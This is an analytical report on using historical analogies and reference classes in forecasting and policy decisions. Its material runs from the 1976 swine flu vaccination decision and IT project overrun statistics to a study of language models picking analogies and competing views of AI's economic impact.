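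In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions for predicting from an analogy that don't depend on counting similarities. The features the two cases share must be causally related to the feature being predicted. The target also must not have been shown to lack the essential properties and causal relations of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. The total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and Hesse thought physicists had to give up the analogy when they discovered that this isn't true of heat.

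Paul Bartha revised these conditions in 2010. His first condition is that the shared features have a clear connection to the outcome in the source case. His second is that the same connection could hold in the target case, with no known critical difference that would prevent it. Bartha also pointed out that whether a difference is critical depends on the prediction. For example, a difference between two epidemics may invalidate a forecast of deaths without affecting a forecast of infections.

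A historical analogy supports a prediction only if the likeness is structural and no known difference would stop the earlier cause from having the same effect again.

One objection is that people sometimes draw good analogies before they know the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he inferred that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this one. But Franklin wanted the analogy to justify an experiment, and a strong correlation is enough for that. A government that can't test an analogy before acting on it needs better grounds.

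The philosopher John Norton objects more generally that the search for a formal test is hopeless, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject, which someone has to investigate. This seems right, and it limits what Hesse's and Bartha's conditions can do. Officials can use them to decide which facts to look for, but not to settle disagreements among historians about why something happened.

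### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, came down with flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. Most of the recruits had the ordinary strain of the time, Victoria, but in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four of them, including the man who had died. This virus was related to the one that experts held responsible for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and about 500,000 in the United States.

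In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) used files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By March, investigators had found thirteen cases at Fort Dix and signs that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits, but no human outbreak anywhere else in the world. The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March, and three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, completed a memorandum recommending that the government vaccinate the whole population. On 24 March President Ford announced the programme and asked Congress for $135 million.

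The comparison with 1918 became more alarming as it moved up the government. Several committee members thought a pandemic possible but fairly unlikely, and none expected an exact repeat of 1918. Sencer's memorandum called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and mentioned the 1918 death toll, but didn't predict how severe a new pandemic would be. On 15 March David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was returning and was projected to kill one million Americans, twice the 1918 toll in a population that had also doubled.

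A table of likenesses and differences, drawn up in mid-March 1976 from what officials then knew, might have looked like this.

| | 1918 | March 1976 | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likeness:** virus | Swine-type, according to experts | A related swine-type virus | Few people under 50 have antibodies, but the virus need not be as deadly |
| **Likeness:** transmission | Between people, worldwide | Between people, in one camp | A pandemic is possible |
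| **Likeness:** age groups at risk | Many deaths among young adults | Most people under 50 are susceptible | Vaccinating only the old and sick would not be enough |
| **Difference:** extent | A pandemic | No outbreak outside Fort Dix, where Victoria is dominant | A pandemic is less likely, although the flu season is ending |
| **Difference:** severity | The deadliest flu known to modern medicine | One death, with up to 500 infected | Mass deaths are less likely |
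| **Difference:** treatment | No antibiotics | Antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia | Fewer patients would die of complications |
| **Difference:** vaccine | None available in time | Possible before next winter | Officials can prepare |
| **Unclear** | | Whether the virus is spreading unnoticed, and how virulent it is | Either answer could change the forecast |
| **Presumed** | | A major change in the virus's surface proteins always leads to a pandemic | This relies mainly on 1957 and 1968 |

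The 1918 flu was a disaster because the virus spread easily and killed an unusually large share of the people it infected. Fort Dix offered some evidence that its virus spread easily, but almost none that it was unusually deadly. Officials were most impressed that the virus was of the same type as in 1918. But experts believed that this type had kept causing mild flu in people through the 1920s, so the type alone could not explain why so many had died in 1918.

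But no known difference ruled out a catastrophe. Antibiotics would have saved many people with bacterial pneumonia, but an unknown number of the 1918 victims had died of the flu itself. The comparison therefore justified preparing for a pandemic, but not forecasting a million deaths.

Odds would have made this clearer. Most members of the advisory committee put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they kept these figures to themselves. Some may have had a similar figure in mind for the chance that a pandemic would be severe. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a severe pandemic between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. Mathews and Ford heard only that the probability was "unknown". In July, after months without another outbreak, Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official under Mathews, replied that a pandemic was still possible and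 its probability still unknown. This was true, but most specialists by then thought a pandemic less likely than in March. A numerical estimate could have shown that change, for example by falling from 10% to 2%.

At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, and how this would depend on the progress of the preparations and the disease. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered. In April Alexander wrote to Sencer that the government should make the vaccine but hold off using it unless there was another outbreak.

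By June, Albert Sabin, who developed a polio vaccine, had come to a similar view. He had stood beside Ford at the March announcement, but no swine flu had appeared since, even in the southern hemisphere, where winter was beginning. The government's advisers voted to continue anyway, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. If the advisers had agreed in March on what evidence would make them wait, they might have found it easier to act on it in June.

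Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by 16 December. Officials then suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. According to estimates from January 1977, about one in 105,000 vaccinated people developed it, eleven times the rate among the unvaccinated, and one in two million died. For 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn, doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

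### What the test would have changed

The main change would probably have been to separate making the vaccine from using it. Manufacturers had to know within about two weeks whether to buy the eggs in which they grew vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate people. Sencer's memorandum combined the two choices in one "go or no go" decision. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that he could have made vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. With that rule, mass vaccination would not have started in 1976.

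The test would not have changed the order for vaccine, since every member of the committee thought the chance of a pandemic was too large to ignore. It might not have changed the politics either. Mathews said later that any probability above zero was enough for action, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low. Officials also could not have learned from a comparison with 1918 that single doses worked poorly in children or that insurers would refuse to cover the manufacturers. They could have discovered these problems only by thinking through how the programme would work.

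The pandemic never came, but rough arithmetic suggests that vaccination was not a mistake. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million Americans, a 1 in 2,500 chance of one means 400 expected deaths, and a 1 in 25 chance means 40,000. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths, based on a later estimate of the vaccine's risk. Nobody had that estimate in March, and the vaccine would not have prevented every flu death, but even a sceptic could have considered vaccination a reasonable gamble. The committee members recalled their odds long after the event, when they knew that no pandemic had come, and may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

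The better criticism is that the government could have kept the vaccine ready and waited, though this too is easier to say in hindsight. CDC staff argued that most vaccination programmes would need two to three months, and the vaccine another two weeks to work, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months. The programme's record partly supports this argument. In the second week of November it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have needed more than seven months to vaccinate 200 million. Some state officials insisted that they could have done it in six weeks if people had been able to see the danger, but nobody had tested that claim. Waiting was therefore also risky, and whether it was the better choice depended on how fast the states could have acted.

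### A five-question check

This report condenses Neustadt and May's procedure and Hesse's and Bartha's conditions into the five-question check, which is short enough to use in a meeting.

1. What does the analogy predict?
2. What caused that outcome in the source case?
3. Is the cause present now?
4. Which difference would break the analogy?
5. What observation would tell?

The first question requires a prediction specific enough to put odds on. "Another 1918" could mean a pandemic, a deadly pandemic or a million deaths, and these have different probabilities. The second and third questions follow Hesse and Bartha, so the staff first identify what caused the old outcome and then look for that cause in the new case. The fourth focuses the list of differences on those that could block that cause, and the fifth is Alexander's question. To answer these questions properly, the staff still need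 to separate facts from presumptions and learn how the problem arose.

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, describes a hypothetical drone manufacturer that wants to stop selling drones and charge customers by the flight hour, while keeping ownership and paying for maintenance. Razors and blades may be the first analogy that comes to mind, because both businesses have a durable product and continuing income. This analogy implies that the continuing income will be profitable. Razor companies profit because customers keep buying blades for more than they cost to make, but the drone company would supply spare parts at its own expense.

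Rolls-Royce offers a better comparison. It kept ownership of some of its jet engines, charged airlines by the hour and bore the cost of breakdowns. If that arrangement was profitable because the hourly fees exceeded the cost of keeping the engines running, it could be profitable for drones too. The analogy would fail if drones crashed so often that no customer would pay a fee high enough to cover the cost, and a few trial contracts would be enough to find out.

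There is little direct evidence that likeness tables improve decisions. Donato defends them with historical cases and cites no trial comparing teams that used the method with teams that did not. Kennedy's advisers did not have this method, which Neustadt and May published 24 years later, and the two men knew how each of their cases had ended. Students solved the tumour puzzle more often after comparing two similar stories, which shows that comparison can reveal a shared structure, but the students had no policy to defend. Forecasters have tested a related technique, structured analogies, but to predict outcomes rather than to choose policies.

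A careful comparison can give false reassurance, as McGeorge Bundy's 1965 memorandum on the French war in Vietnam did. The best argument for a table of likenesses and differences is that it takes little effort to make and leaves a written record others can criticise.

### Language models as analogy finders

Neustadt and May's exercises can be used only after somebody has thought of an analogy. Language models are trained on far more historical writing than any official has read, so they are a natural source of candidates. Sen and colleagues tested whether the models can also identify which candidate fits.

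The researchers gave 199 business school students two stories and then one of two business problems. One story was the old puzzle about destroying a tumour with converging rays, and its solution also applied to a factory's supply problem. The other story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survive to be seen. Recognising that mistake helped solve the other problem, which was about staff training. About half the students received a hint that one of the stories could help, but nobody told them which.

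Eight language models did the same tasks. Three of them, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The other five were Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3. Each model attempted each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, for 512 responses in all. GPT-5 judged whether the answers used the right causal idea.

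With the hint, 9% of students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the training problem. The reasoning models solved between 60% and 100%. But a solver can find the answer without using either story, so the researchers also asked each person or model which story they had used. They calculated precision, the share of claimed analogies that were right, and recall, the share of right analogies that the solver used.

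The students were cautious. Without a hint, they claimed to have used a story 20 times and chose the right one 16 times, although 107 of them could have used one. With the hint, most models had perfect or nearly perfect recall, while the students' recall was only 20% to 40%. But the models also made more false matches, although the reasoning models reached precision of up to 90%.

When the reasoning models chose the wrong story, at least half of their mistakes concerned causal structure rather than surface details. In a recurrent example, a model recommended splitting a company's training programme by department, just as the doctor splits one strong ray into several weak ones. The argument is coherent but has nothing to do with survivorship bias. Such a mistake is harder to catch than a silly resemblance because it looks like careful analysis.

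Sen and colleagues suggest that models should propose analogies and people should choose among them. Their experiment gives better support for having people choose than for having models propose. The models had to pick from two stories they had just read, which is much easier than searching history for a useful precedent. Their recall was also high with the hint but near zero without it for almost all of them, so they may have taken the hint as an instruction to use an analogy.

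The study also tested models that are old by December 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and o3-mini from January 2025. With the hint, the reasoning models were already close to the students in precision, and the researchers expected the gap to keep changing as models improved. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would choose the wrong analogy. The effect of the hint is still a reason to word requests carefully. An official who asks a model which past case a new problem resembles has already implied that there is one. It would be safer to allow the answer "none" and to ask what caused the outcome in each case the model proposes.

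## How do several past cases become a forecast?

An official who has discarded the weak analogies may still have several sound ones with different outcomes. Forecasters have three main procedures for turning these into a prediction. In structured analogies, experts supply the cases and an administrator applies a fixed rule to them. Similarity weighting averages the outcomes, giving the most similar cases the most weight. Reference class forecasting starts with the record of a whole class of past cases and moves the forecaster's own estimate towards it.

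The usual alternative is to ask an expert what will happen. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested how well experts do this, using descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Participants chose the outcome from a list. Experts were right 32% of the time and students 29%, while guessing would have achieved 28%. People the researchers surveyed had expected the experts to reach 45%.

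The researchers also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. These students were right 33% of the time, the same rate as students who just picked the most likely outcome. Asking about a class of cases apparently helps little if the forecaster has no actual cases in mind.

### Structured analogies

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposes a five-step method in which experts supply the evidence but don't make the forecast.

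1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists the likenesses and differences, scores each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
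5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand. The simplest rule is to adopt the outcome of the analogy with the highest score.

For example, one expert considered whether a telecommunications company would succeed in a hostile bid for another. The expert gave a score of 8 to a bank takeover in which the bid had succeeded at about the price offered. A merger of government agencies scored 4 and matched a takeover at a much higher price. A merger of two facilities scored 3 and matched the purchase of only part of the business. Because the bank takeover scored highest, the rule predicts that the telecommunications bid will succeed at the price offered.

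Green and Armstrong tried the method on the same eight conflicts. Averaged across the conflicts, its forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. It did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight. The largest gain was in the water dispute, where it was right 92% of the time and unaided experts 50%. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where it was right 57% of the time and unaided experts 73%. Almost everyone got the takeover wrong, and only one of the twelve structured forecasts for it was right.

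Experts who thought of two or more analogies forecast correctly 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Accuracy rose to 60% when experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. Years of experience in conflict management did not improve accuracy.

The fixed rule also seems to have been useful. After filling in the questionnaire, the experts gave their predictions, and 22 of these contradicted the expert's own analogies. A quarter of the 22 were right, whereas the rule would have been right in 45% of the same cases.

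This evidence is encouraging but thin. The 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts, so by the usual formula the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Experts chose whether to take part, and the researchers did not assign them to methods at random, so those who returned a completed questionnaire may have been unusually knowledgeable or careful. Nearly a third of the responses from people asked to use the method contained no analogy. Every target case was also a conflict with three to six possible outcomes, and predicting which one will occur is simpler than predicting a cost or a date.

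Later studies have mostly tested a looser version, in which the experts recall and score analogies but then make the forecast themselves. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) applied it to two digital policies of a European government. One offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The government had set these incentives without forecasting how many people would take them up. Twenty experts made unaided forecasts, and another twenty recalled analogies first, which improved accuracy by 8.4%. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which participants forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This improved accuracy by 27%. A group of five who shared their analogies over dinner improved accuracy the most, by 54.4%.

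But the dinner produced only five forecasts, and all five guests were experts. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the analogies, the discussion or the choice of guests.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami reported a similar pattern in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, where business students predicted how many of its scientific objectives a disguised space mission would achieve. Unaided, 22.6% chose the correct range out of five. With analogies 27.3% did, and among groups the figure was 57.1%. The first increase came from a drop in participants, since 12 of 53 students were right unaided and 12 of 44 were right with analogies. The groups worked after their members had tried the problem alone, and they had laptops and an internet connection.

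Green and Armstrong found no benefit from discussion. In their test, experts who consulted colleagues were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%. Pooling analogies may help when each person can recall only one, as was typical in the study of digital policies, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

### Similarity weighting

Adopting the outcome of the closest analogy means ignoring the others. Similarity weighting uses them all:

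forecast = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, where each case's weight is usually a score for its similarity to the new case. Suppose a ministry took 12, 24 and 36 months to introduce three earlier computer systems, and officials score their similarity to a new system at 8, 4 and 3. The forecast is (8 × 12 + 4 × 24 + 3 × 36) ÷ (8 + 4 + 3), or 20 months, compared with a plain average of 24.

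If the outcomes are events instead of numbers, the same calculation gives each one a probability. In the takeover example, the bid has an 8 in 15 (53%) chance of succeeding at the price offered. The higher price has a 27% chance, and the partial purchase has a 20% chance. These probabilities are more useful than the single prediction because they show that, based on the expert's own cases, there is nearly an even chance of some other result.

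*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests of forecasts from sets of cases. In the first, on private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment. A team forecast the return on a current investment by going through the investment's plan step by step, and its median estimate was about 50%. The team then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and its estimate was more than double the return on the most similar. The gap strongly suggests optimism, but it does not show what the investment eventually earned.

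In the second test, which Lovallo describes in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, the researchers predicted films' box-office revenue. They chose 40 reference films by genre, actors and story line. People who had seen only a poster and a short description then rated how similar each one was to the new film. By combining these ratings with ordinary predictors such as the budget, the researchers forecast revenue better than regression models that used the predictors alone. Lovallo puts the average error at 25%.

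Lovallo offered the technique to a studio head who normally used one analogy, or at most two, and who put the studio's average error at 100%. That figure is rough, since the studio head's own example was a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 50% of the forecast. The studio head still declined, explaining that nobody in the job for a few years wants evidence that they should have chosen different films.

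Weighting did not help in every test. Green and Armstrong tried four rules that used all 210 of their experts' analogies, some counting them and others weighting them by similarity. These rules were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. One plausible reason for the difference from the film study is that the film researchers had 40 cases, selected in the same way, while most of the conflict experts had one or two good analogies and perhaps a poor third. Lovallo and two co-authors acknowledged elsewhere that nobody had yet proved the technique on infrastructure projects.

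The weights are also less precise than the formula suggests. A case scored 8 out of 10 does not necessarily deserve twice the influence of a case scored 4, and people may give high scores for superficial similarity. A forecaster can reduce the second problem by first applying the five-question check to each case and giving a case no weight if the cause of its outcome is absent from the target.

### Reference class forecasting

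The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team designing a school curriculum on decision making in Israel. As Green and Armstrong retell the story, Kahneman asked each member how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects to recall comparable teams. The colleague said that about 40% of them had given up, that none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and that the present team was probably below average. The team took eight years. The colleague had already known about the earlier teams when making the first estimate but had not used that knowledge.

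Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why people who plan from the details of a project tend to be too optimistic. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or storms. If a project is exposed to ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance of occurring, it has a 65% chance of meeting at least one. A planner who takes the outside view uses the record of similar projects, which already includes the effects of such problems, so the planner doesn't have to imagine each one.

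Their corrective procedure also has five steps.

1. Choose a reference class of similar cases whose outcomes you know or can estimate.
2. Work out the distribution of those outcomes, including the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case.
4. Judge how predictable the outcome is, as a correlation r between past estimates and results. An r of 0 means that the estimates were worthless, and an r of 1 that they tracked the results perfectly.
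5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), by Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, gives the example of a planner who expects a railway to cost $4 billion when similar railways cost $7 billion on average. If r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The estimate would be $7 billion if r were 0 and $4 billion if r were 1.

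Forecasters need this correction because their impressions are usually more extreme than the evidence justifies. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who finds a manuscript better than 95% of comparable novels and therefore expects its sales to be in the top 5%. But sales depend on much besides the editor's opinion, so the best forecast lies between the top 5% and the average. The less the editor's past impressions have predicted sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

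One weakness of the formula is that a correlation can't detect a bias shared by every estimate. If planners always predicted exactly half the final cost, r would be 1 and the formula would change nothing. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* partly avoids this by having the planner look at the distribution first and then say where the new project belongs in it. Another remedy is to forecast the cost overrun instead of the cost. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this for a different reason, which is that planners can compare overruns even between development projects with nothing else in common.

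Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, developed a simpler method based on past overruns. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how the forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution. For a budget, the forecaster ranks the past overruns from smallest to largest, asks the funder how much risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and reads off the percentage to add, called the uplift. Under the figures the UK Department for Transport adopted, a funder willing to accept a 50% risk adds 15% to the estimate for a road and 40% for a railway. Reducing the risk to 20% raises the uplift for a road to 32%.

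Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, for Line 2 of a planned tram system in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers compared the line with 46 rail projects. Adding 40% to the base cost gave a budget of £357 million, with a 50% risk of going over. Reducing that risk to 20% required £400 million, about 57% above the base cost. The promoters' allowance was therefore too small even for a client willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget.

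### Accuracy and objections

The Edinburgh forecast illustrates the method well but doesn't test it well, because the line that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned routes and so the forecast for Line 2 can't be compared with a final cost. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, provides a better test, using data from completed projects. It found that reference class forecasts of both cost and duration were more accurate than those from the standard methods, which simulate a project's tasks or extrapolate from its progress so far. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and there are still few direct comparisons considering how widely governments have adopted the method.

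The forecast can only be as reliable as the records behind it, and records of IT projects have been especially unreliable. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research firm, reported that software projects exceeded their budgets by 189% on average, and government advisers repeated the figure for years. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) found that other surveys reported far smaller overruns, and that the Standish Group's sample may have over-represented failed projects. A ministry that used 189% as its base rate would have rejected many reasonable proposals.

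A sample can also make past projects look too successful if it includes only finished ones, since abandoned projects often leave no final cost. In Kahneman's example, the seven-year minimum describes only the 60% of teams that finished. A forecaster can report the abandonment rate separately. Kahneman's team would then have heard that it had a 40% chance of never finishing its curriculum, and that finishing would take at least seven years. The size of an overrun also depends on which budget it is compared with. The British uplifts are highest when a project first enters the funding programme and lowest at final approval, so an uplift calculated from one stage will mislead at another.

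Promoters who want their project approved can also choose a reference class that makes it look good. The risk is realistic because some already distort ordinary forecasts. In a study of 234 transport projects that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors cite, deliberately slanted forecasts were a main stated cause of wrong traffic predictions for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Railways typically compete for discretionary grants, which rewards optimism, while road agencies tend to receive their money as a block.

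Lovallo advises everyone involved, including the most senior decision maker, to agree on the class before anyone sees what it implies. Governments can also take the choice away from the promoter, as the UK did for transport. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, replace the choice with a computed rule. They object that people who pick cases by hand pick those that come easily to mind, a criticism they make of both structured analogies and the film study.

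One way to forecast a company's sales is to find past companies that were close to it on one measure and use their growth as the forecast distribution. Researchers tested several measures on 21,808 American firms, using only data a forecaster would have had at the time. If the distributions are right, one outcome in ten should fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. Past operating margins (profit from operations as a share of sales) were particularly good predictors, though an analyst choosing by intuition would more likely have picked firms in the same industry.

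The test is possible only because the data include over 300,000 yearly observations. A ministry with thirty usable projects can't find the best rule by trial. It also faces a dilemma that Kahneman and Tversky described. A broad class may include projects too different to be informative, while a narrow one may contain too few to show the range of outcomes. It is more honest for the ministry to calculate the forecast from two or three defensible classes and show the decision maker how much the answer changes.

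A generous budget may also encourage people to spend it. British transport officials proposed a safeguard against this in 2006. If a project needed more money after approval, the local authority would pay at least half of any increase within a set allowance, and all of any increase beyond it. The uplift would then protect the funder from a bad forecast without giving the authority a reason to spend the extra money.

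### A ministry's budget for AI agents

Suppose a ministry wants AI agents to sort benefit claims, request missing documents and draft decisions for staff to approve. Its project team estimates that it will cost £40 million to connect the agents to existing databases, test them, train staff and pay for the first two years of use. This section checks that estimate against overruns on real projects.

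Past public IT projects are an obvious reference class. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects, 92% of them at public agencies and most in the United States. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner published newer figures in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which defines a very large overrun as 50% or more.

| | Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) | Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023) |
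|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 27% | 73% |
| Share of projects with very large overruns | 1 in 6 | 18% |
| Average overrun among those projects | 200% | 447% |
| Implied average for all other projects | 8% under budget | 9% under budget |
| Average final cost of a £40 million project | £51 million | £69 million |
| Average final cost if the overrun is very large | £120 million | £219 million |

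The implied averages are calculated from the figures above them. In both datasets, a minority of projects with very large overruns accounts for the whole average overrun, and the other projects finished slightly under budget on average. Railways are different because even an ordinary railway project goes well over budget.

The team expects to exceed the budget by only 10% because a pilot went well. Suppose the ministry's past predictions of overruns had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual overruns. With the 2011 average, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives 27 + 0.2 × (10 − 27), an overrun of about 24% and a final cost of £49 million. With the 2023 average, it gives about 60%, or £64 million.

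These two answers are £15 million apart because very large overruns make the average unstable. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) and found that the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. One new extreme overrun can noticeably shift the average of such a class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the outside view may also fail to predict an overrun larger than any in the record.

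For a single project, the share of past projects that stayed within a given limit is a safer guide than the average overrun. In the 2023 figures, 82% of projects overran by less than 50% or not at all, so a £40 million project would have about an 18% chance of exceeding £60 million. The ministry could give the team £40 million, hold £20 million in a reserve that the team needs permission to use, and decide in advance to stop or redesign the project if the forecast cost passes £60 million. A finance ministry that funds dozens of such projects still has to consider the average, because it will pay for some of the very large overruns.

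A rollout of agents may belong in this class because much of the work is the same. The ministry still has to clean up old records, write a contract, connect different suppliers' systems, and retrain staff, and managers may change their requirements halfway through. If these tasks caused the past overruns, the likeness is structural, even though the agents are new. The 2022 study suggests that the extreme overruns may come from dependencies between the parts of a system, where a change in one part forces changes in others. An agent that works across six databases has many such dependencies.

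Other features could make a forecast based on the past record too pessimistic. A ministry can try agents on one type of claim in one office and stop at little cost if they perform badly, whereas many older systems were useless until complete. Agents can also write and test some of the software that connects them to the databases, which may make the riskiest part of the project cheaper.

Some differences suggest higher costs. The ministry pays for much of an agent's work by use, so its bill depends on how many claims arrive, how many steps each one takes and what the supplier charges. A supplier may withdraw or replace a model during the project, and the ministry would then have to repeat its tests. Staff may need to check far more of the drafts than the pilot suggested. Agents can also make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, and the cost of correcting those decisions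 might never appear in the project's accounts.

The ministry could deal with the mismatch by splitting the budget. Suppose £30 million of the £40 million is for integration, testing and training, and £10 million is for use. The overrun data apply fairly well to the first part, and a 50% allowance raises it to £45 million. They are of little help with the second, which the ministry could forecast from the pilot's cost per claim, including the time staff spend on checks. If that cost could plausibly double, the ministry should plan for up to £65 million in total. This is close to the earlier limit of £60 million, but the ministry now knows that £10 million of the possible increase depends on a figure it can measure in the first few months.

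## Which reference class does AI belong to, and how have past forecasts fared?

A ministry that budgets for AI agents can compare its project with thousands of earlier IT projects, but someone forecasting the effects of AI as a whole has no such record and must first decide what kind of thing AI is.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers and marathon runners her age die at different rates, and the insurer may have no records of people who do both. She belongs to all of these classes, and there is no rule for deciding which one's rate applies to her.

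The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that any theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions runs into some version of this problem, including theories that don't define probability as a frequency. His answer is that a probability always depends on what one takes as given, so the woman has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs. He concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which to act on.

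More data helps when there are many predictions to make. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. An analyst who forecasts the sales of thousands of companies can test which classes work best, but the spread of AI will happen only once.

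### What three classes predict

The technology analyst Benedict Evans puts AI in the same class as the smartphone. In Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn’t What You Think*, he calls it "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". If AI belongs with consumer software of this kind, most people will soon use it and a few companies will make a lot of money, but the world economy will grow at about its usual rate. If it belongs with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, it will raise productivity in most industries, after decades of complementary changes.

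The economist Robin Hanson compares AI to a much rarer kind of event, a jump in the rate of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, that farming populations doubled every 900 years, and that the industrial economy now doubles every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson thinks that machines able to do most mental work could cause another such jump, because an economy could build them far faster than people can raise and educate new workers. A further speedup of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself gives a shorter range, a week to a month.

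| Class | Past cases | Prediction for AI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | Smartphones | Very fast uptake, with little effect on economic growth | Earlier software could not do research or finish long tasks |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the automobile | Higher productivity in most industries after decades | AI may help firms to reorganise faster |
| Changes in the rate of growth | Farming, industry | World output doubles within weeks or months | There are only two cases, and records of the first are poor |

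The third class is also a poor guide to timing. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. It had already doubled ten times in the industrial era when Hanson wrote, so the next change looked overdue. When he added the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, his estimate for the next change moved to about 2075.

Experts are divided between these classes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. On average, they gave a 63% chance that AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the automobile, which leaves 37% for something smaller (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They also gave about a one in three chance that AI will reach the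 level of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. This top group is broader than Hanson's class, since the printing press did not make the economy grow 60 times faster.

Such figures depend heavily on how the survey words its questions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found an error about one question. That question asked panellists to predict other people's judgements rather than the outcome itself.

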